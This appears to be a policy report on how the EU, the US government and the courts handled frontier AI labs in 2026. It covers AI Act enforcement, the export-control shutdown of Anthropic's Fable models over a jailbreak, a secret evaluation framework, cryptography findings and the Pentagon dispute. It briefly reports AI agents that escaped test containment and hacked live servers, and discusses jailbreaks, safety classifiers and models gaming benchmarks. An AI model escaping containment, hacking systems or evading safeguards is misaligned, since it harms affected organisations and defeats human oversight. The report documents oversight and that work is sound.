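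On 31 July the Commission said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). It took its first formal step in August, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, the questions included how labs prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access outside evaluators get, what labs do about those evaluators' recommendations, and how labs monitor the use of released models.

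Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the Scientific Panel more detail on 9 October, when it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, self-improving AI and whether people can still monitor advanced models. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

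OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, drawing on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office's legal power mattered here because a tester who relies on consent could only have asked again.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

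### Does the Act cover research?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. According to *Recital 25*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers wanted to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research, and they extended the exclusion to work on commercial products. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion puts the 2026 incidents outside the Commission's authority, because both happened during tests. The labs can also cite the European Commission's own public guidance that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act.

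A possible answer in Stanciuc's account is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. A lab that sells a systemic-risk model must assess the risks of developing it as well as those of using it, and the code of practice extends that assessment to the model's whole life, including before release. The Commission could therefore penalise the lab for assessing the risks badly and use the escape as evidence. That argument seems strong for a model that was on sale when it escaped, but is much weaker for one the lab had not released.

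The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could matter here. The model that attacked Hugging Face's live servers had certainly reached the real world. But OpenAI had meant to keep it in a closed environment, and lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind when they wrote the clause. It would be strange for a lab to come under the Act only because its containment failed, although that is also when outsiders begin to bear the risk. The labs can also argue that the breaches came before 2 August, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, even though the duties themselves had applied for a year.

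Months before the escapes, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had considered the wider question of whether the Act covers a model that a lab uses only internally, for example to write its own code. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

He starts from the rule that the Act applies to an AI system once a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The rules for models apply only once a model is on the market. Under the preamble, however, a model counts as on the market once its maker has built it into a system and put that system into service. Labs usually have to do this to get much use from a model, because it needs tools, computing time and access to files. So if a lab's European staff use an internal coding agent, the lab would already have to meet all the duties for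 the model inside it.

Pistillo reads the exemptions narrowly. In his view, Article 2(8) exempts testing only until the lab starts using the model, even if nobody outside the lab ever uses it. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but the preamble treats research aimed at products separately. To tell the two kinds of research apart, he borrows the criteria of scale and purpose from EU chemicals law. A small model that scientists train with a deliberate flaw in order to study it would be exempt, while a model that improves the lab's next product would not be.

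He accepts that this boundary is blurred and that the main question is still open. One passage of the preamble supports the opposite reading, because it exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission (2024) has taken a stricter line on models with systemic risk. A preamble can help judges interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the EU's courts may have to settle the question.

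### Danger before release

The research gap does limited damage when the danger comes from customers using a product. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, for example, mostly harms people after its release, when the Act clearly applies. A superintelligence project could do its worst harm before release, because a lab can keep its best model internal for a long time and use it to help build the next one. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

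If each generation of AI models speeds up work on the next, a lab could go through several generations without selling any of them. It might have good commercial reasons for this, because renting out a model that excels at AI research would help rivals catch up. The most dangerous system would then never reach the market, and on the lawyers' reading of Article 2(8), much of the work leading to it would fall outside the Act.

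On Pistillo's reading, the Act would cover some of this work, but only if the lab used the system or its output in the EU, and a project could keep both in the United States. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could include a government-run superintelligence project. A project with nothing to sell would also have little reason to fear losing the European market.

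The Commission could still find out about a dangerous internal model. The notification rule may alert it to a large training run, and people working with AI companies can report violations to the AI Office through a secure channel. The Office would then have to establish that the Act applied to the model before it could intervene.

### California and New York

The federal testing framework in the United States is voluntary, but two states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also expressly requires them to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models, so it is clearer than the EU Act on this point. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation.

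New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and its main duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027. Labs will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the labs. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state gave its officials a power comparable to the Commission's power to take a model off the market.

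### Cost and delay

European industry has complained about the AI Act for years. The Decision Magazine reports that companies including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz have warned that the Act's demands could make Europe less competitive in advanced AI. The European Parliament and Council accepted part of the complaint and in July 2026 passed a simplification law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission had proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The enforcement date for the model rules did not change.

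That distinction was sensible, because rules on high-risk uses affect many ordinary companies, while the systemic-risk duties fall mainly on those that can pay for 10²⁵ operations. Most of the leading Western labs signed the code of practice, which suggests that they can accept those duties. European users may wait longer for some products, but the figures Smith cites on delayed releases suggest that the extra burden is modest.

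The political consequences could be greater. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. The Commission owns no frontier lab and would lose little directly if OpenAI had to stop work, so in that respect it is independent of the developer. But it has to consider European exporters before fining an American company. Its interests are also mixed because it wants Europe to have a strong AI industry of its own.

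Delay is also a problem on the regulator's side. Labs get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, they can see the Commission's file, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. These safeguards hold the Commission to account, but they take time. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law in December 2023, against the social network X, and fined it in December 2025.

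Britain's institute found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, models would be completing tasks about 28 times as long by the end of a two-year case. The Commission can act sooner under its emergency power, but it has not yet used that power against an American lab.

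## The US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models within a day, something the European Commission has not yet tried to do to an American lab. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and the testing system President Trump had just set up was voluntary, so officials used an export law.

### Executive Order 14409

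Trump signed Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal agencies, on 2 June. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the cyber danger it posed. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks.

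They first had to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems.

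Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. Under it, a lab could ask whether a model in development was covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The lab and the government would choose those partners together.

A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reported that Trump put off signing an earlier version because he worried it would get "in the way" of America's lead over China. Some officials wanted to make the testing compulsory. David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former head of AI policy, secured both the shorter period and the voluntary approach, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). He and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also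 pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release one.

The clause only stops officials from interpreting that one section as granting a licensing power. Another provision preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The benchmark also covers only hacking. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other risks grow faster. The last two matter most for a superintelligence project. A model that greatly sped up AI research but was poor at hacking would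 fall outside the order.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and would refuse most requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Before the launch, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

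The most detailed account of the next few days is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called senior officials and shared a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its intervention surprised many people. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

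On Friday 12 June officials talked to Anthropic for hours but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

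The letter barred only foreigners from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

### Two accounts of the danger

Administration officials described Anthropic as careless. One told FOX Business that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Several sources told the outlet that the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. Officials said the jailbreak gave users of Fable the full hacking abilities of the restricted model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein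 (2026), Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said it had seen the technique expose only a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. A source close to the company told FOX Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic also argued that no lab can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It said labs would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

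The two accounts of Friday's calls may differ less than they seem to. A company that is willing to fix a flaw can still be unwilling to shut down a product within 90 minutes over a threat nobody has described to it. The more important disagreement is about what the jailbreak could do.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the examples in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

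Katie Moussouris, an outside specialist who heads the company Luta Security, read the report and agreed that the government had overreacted, calling its response "way out of line" with the report. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions that ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reviewer whom both sides had chosen.

This evidence makes it unlikely that the examples in the report were dangerous in themselves. But a determined attacker might have used the same technique to produce something worse, and the other companies that called may have had further evidence. Anthropic's argument about recalls is fairly strong, since Britain's institute had got past the safeguards of every system it tried. A government that knows this and still permits releases must consider some jailbreaks tolerable, and in June the US government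 had no published standard for deciding which.

If officials honestly believed that anyone with an account could obtain a cyber weapon, they had a case for acting first and checking later, because a short shutdown would do modest harm and they could reverse it. That argument justifies a shutdown of a few days better than one of almost three weeks.

### What CAISI contributed

The Commerce Department, which issued the ban, also employed the specialists best placed to judge whether it was necessary. They worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that examines frontier models by agreement with the labs. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency.

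It is unclear whether anyone asked them in time. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that controls exports. In July he told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was a job for CAISI. The letter came less than a day after Amazon's call. CAISI might have checked a simple jailbreak in that time, but Kessler's answer does not establish that it did.

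CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before the models returned. According to Anthropic, they examined the original version and an improved one, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published the assessment. If Anthropic reported it fairly, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the ban.

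### How an export rule can stop a model

American law requires companies to obtain a licence before they export certain goods, software and technology. The government normally publishes a list of controlled items, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can also send an individual company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

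Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter nonetheless required permission for every foreign person, even a Canadian office worker. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds so broadly.

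The harder legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When a user in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's computers process it and send back an answer, but the model weights never leave the company. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule fits a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights, but it fits a foreign customer much less well because the customer receives only the model's answers.

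Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why remote access to a model may not count as an export. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself. Companies had also relied since 2009 on the bureau's opinions that cloud computing is a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that existing law did not already cover such use.

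Commerce could reply that an AI model differs from ordinary cloud software because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Access therefore leaks some of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of distillation. The Harvard essay argues that distillation should not make every chat an export, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code through laborious reverse engineering.

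Rozenshtein offered the government a better argument. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The export would then be the answer itself, once it reached a foreign user. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any forbidden answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible on its face, but to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

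On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had to decide the case.

Export law worked quickly, but it restricts who receives a model, and a lab can build and use one without sending it to any foreigner. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 to develop its successor. Foreign staff could not, and Rozenshtein pointed out that they might include the people needed to repair the safeguards. A similar order would barely affect a superintelligence project that employed only US citizens and sold nothing. The EU's Act has a similar gap before release, for a different reason.

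### The return of the models

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use the model again. Fable 5 stayed offline. Tech Policy Press observed that the letter left the deeper questions about the use of export controls largely unanswered. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

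Before that, Anthropic had changed the safeguards. Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When a request is blocked, Fable tells the user and passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak had further to go before it reached anything harmful.

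The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign technical staff to work beside the testers.
- It would investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide a large amount of compute for government testing.
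- It would help to write a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The commitments gave the government access that it could previously only request. Anthropic presented them as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation and wanted them to lead to binding rules for every lab. However, Anthropic was not negotiating freely, because its main product was offline.

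Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, so that labs and governments could discuss them in the same terms. The scale has five levels, from 0 to 4, and uses four criteria: how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could find the technique. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other criteria.

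The draft uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, as an example. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been dangerous. A model that finds it today would score zero because every security scanner already detects it. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably score zero too. The government might reasonably hesitate to adopt a scale that the labs wrote, but comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can already do is a sensible place to start.

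### A licence in practice

The order appears to have influenced other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had not been sent a letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model, and Mayer Brown reports that the lab called the limit a short-term step. A person familiar with the Fable case had earlier described the situation to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not dare to defy the White House. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that labs now needed permission to release a frontier model.

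Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him how the government could compel the next lab to come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. Companies will find a voluntary test much harder to refuse when the tester's colleagues can shut down their product.

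The same hearing showed how little outside control there was over those tools. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications to the bureau for ordinary export licences, but Kessler said that the Anthropic letter had needed no such review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

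Equal treatment was especially important here because Anthropic had been in court against the Pentagon over a blacklisting that a judge later struck down, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). An administration official said that no other model was as capable as Mythos and that future ones would need to go through the government too. If true, that is a legitimate reason to treat Mythos differently. But without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the order was motivated by security or by a grudge.

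### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework might have supplied those criteria. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had completed it, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials went through it with the companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House had no plans to publish it, so only selected companies would know the details.

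Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes leaked details of the framework, which covers models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "a risk to national security". During the 30-day review, the lab must limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. These conditions restrict how the lab uses the model internally, which the export letter mostly did not do. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a lab could use a model internally for months before submitting it.

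Open models are exempt, and the framework expressly avoids restricting them after release. A check before release matters more for them than for most models, because nobody can recall an open model. The exemption may be meant to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but it also lets a company avoid the review by making its model's weights public.

It makes sense to classify the benchmark, because labs that knew the tests could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might teach attackers something. These reasons don't apply to the list of companies involved or the procedure for handling a disputed result. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs, which did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were, were unhappy.

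The NSA director in effect sets the standard and applies it. A lab that disagrees can't check the threshold, and the order gives it no right it could enforce in court. According to the leaked details, other officials also take part in the review, which provides some protection against one agency's mistakes, but they all work for the same president. The NSA also has its own interest in what it finds, since a model that is good at breaking into computers would help it spy on foreign ones.

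### Bills in Congress

Anthropic had said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Rozenshtein also thought Congress would have to write proper standards if Washington wanted to switch models on and off. Members of Congress were already working on several versions of such a law.

On 4 June, two days after Trump's order, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little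 about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared, was before the House by July. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also give the government that power. Like the Obernolte draft, it would override state AI laws.

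That exchange has delayed agreement. Labs prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, but California's law is already in force and a federal replacement might be weaker. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September. None of the main frontier bills had become law by early December.

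### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The government's next known intervention concerned research inside the labs. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had publicly described two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

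Later findings did affect cryptography in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress. The labs had not broken the main forms of encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials feared China might steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether they all did.

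*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a similar account from the New York Times, in which the NSA had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further research confined to a small team that worked closely with the agency. On 8 December the NSA objected to these reports and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports rely on unnamed sources, so the existence and terms of the request remain in dispute.

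The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, in two official statements. The NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government and the labs coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

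In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The newer federal standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

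Secrecy about the methods is easy to defend, because anyone who learned them could attack old systems until their owners had replaced the software, which takes years. The labs also reported the danger before they released the models, as oversight of a superintelligence project would require. The NSA had the expertise to understand their reports, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency that can test the best models and handle an encryption crisis.

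The NSA's independence is less clear-cut, because code-breakers benefit from weaknesses that nobody else knows about, which gave it a reason to keep these quiet. Instead, it urged organisations to change their encryption, and did so sooner than the labs had expected. This is good evidence that it put defence first on this occasion.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and broadly approves of it. The Fable letter reached the press within days, and a customer could challenge it in court. When the government stops a model before release, there are no customers to complain, and the lab has little reason to antagonise the officials who will judge its next one. If VandeHei's sources are right, the US government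 already decides whether some frontier models can be released, but voters don't know which ones it has refused or why.

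## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: government as customer

Three months before the export order, the US government had tried to punish Anthropic, but that time officials wanted fewer limits on its models. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War) was a customer that wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed, and Anthropic would not permit two of those uses. The company sued, so the government had to file its emails and memos in court. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of them undisputed.

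### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

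Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms. It also couldn't change a model or switch it off after delivering it.

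In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

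### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

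The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

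The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, including at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Over a hundred business customers told the company they were worried. Hegseth's greatest leverage thus came from the many military suppliers that might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

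### What the laws allow

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. The company stays privately owned and is paid, but it cannot refuse. Hegseth wanted to go further and dictate the terms on which the military could use the product.

The Act probably doesn't extend that far. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally reject such an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or wants something the supplier doesn't sell. The government could answer that Claude with fewer contractual limits is the same product, and that Commerce can override the normal rule. That answer would be weaker if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to do things it had learned to refuse. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so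 no court had to decide the question.

A supply-chain-risk designation does the opposite and keeps a supplier out. Hegseth used two laws to impose it. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. Such systems include computers used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. The secretary can exclude a risky supplier from contracts for them after taking three steps:

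1. He consults procurement officials.
2. He finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
3. He notifies Congress, explaining which milder measures he considered and why they would not do.

The law gives Hegseth no power over other agencies' purchases or over a contractor's unrelated business with the supplier. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to boycott Anthropic.

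The second law, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also lets an agency exclude a supplier, which can challenge the decision directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The law blog Notice & Comment called section 4713 a rarely used tool and observed that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

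Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent. Using the Defense Production Act would have implied that the government needed Claude, while the designation implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from. People do make inconsistent threats when they bargain, but each of these laws requires the government to hold a particular belief about the company. Lin took the inconsistency as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

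### How the rest of the industry responded

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the break with Anthropic became public. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day the government blacklisted his company, so his verdict is weak evidence about what OpenAI agreed to. The deal supports Hegseth's claim that he had other suppliers.

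Many people in the industry nevertheless supported Anthropic in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in a personal capacity. Technology trade associations also filed in its support and told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or fair process. OpenAI and Google lost no sales over their employees' support for Anthropic, but they might have lost a contract if they had refused the Pentagon's clause.

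### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict.

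In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, because Congress had aimed the law at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was still negotiating with the company, although the Pentagon's rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

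The government had also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it didn't have the access to do this, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. She struck down the designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

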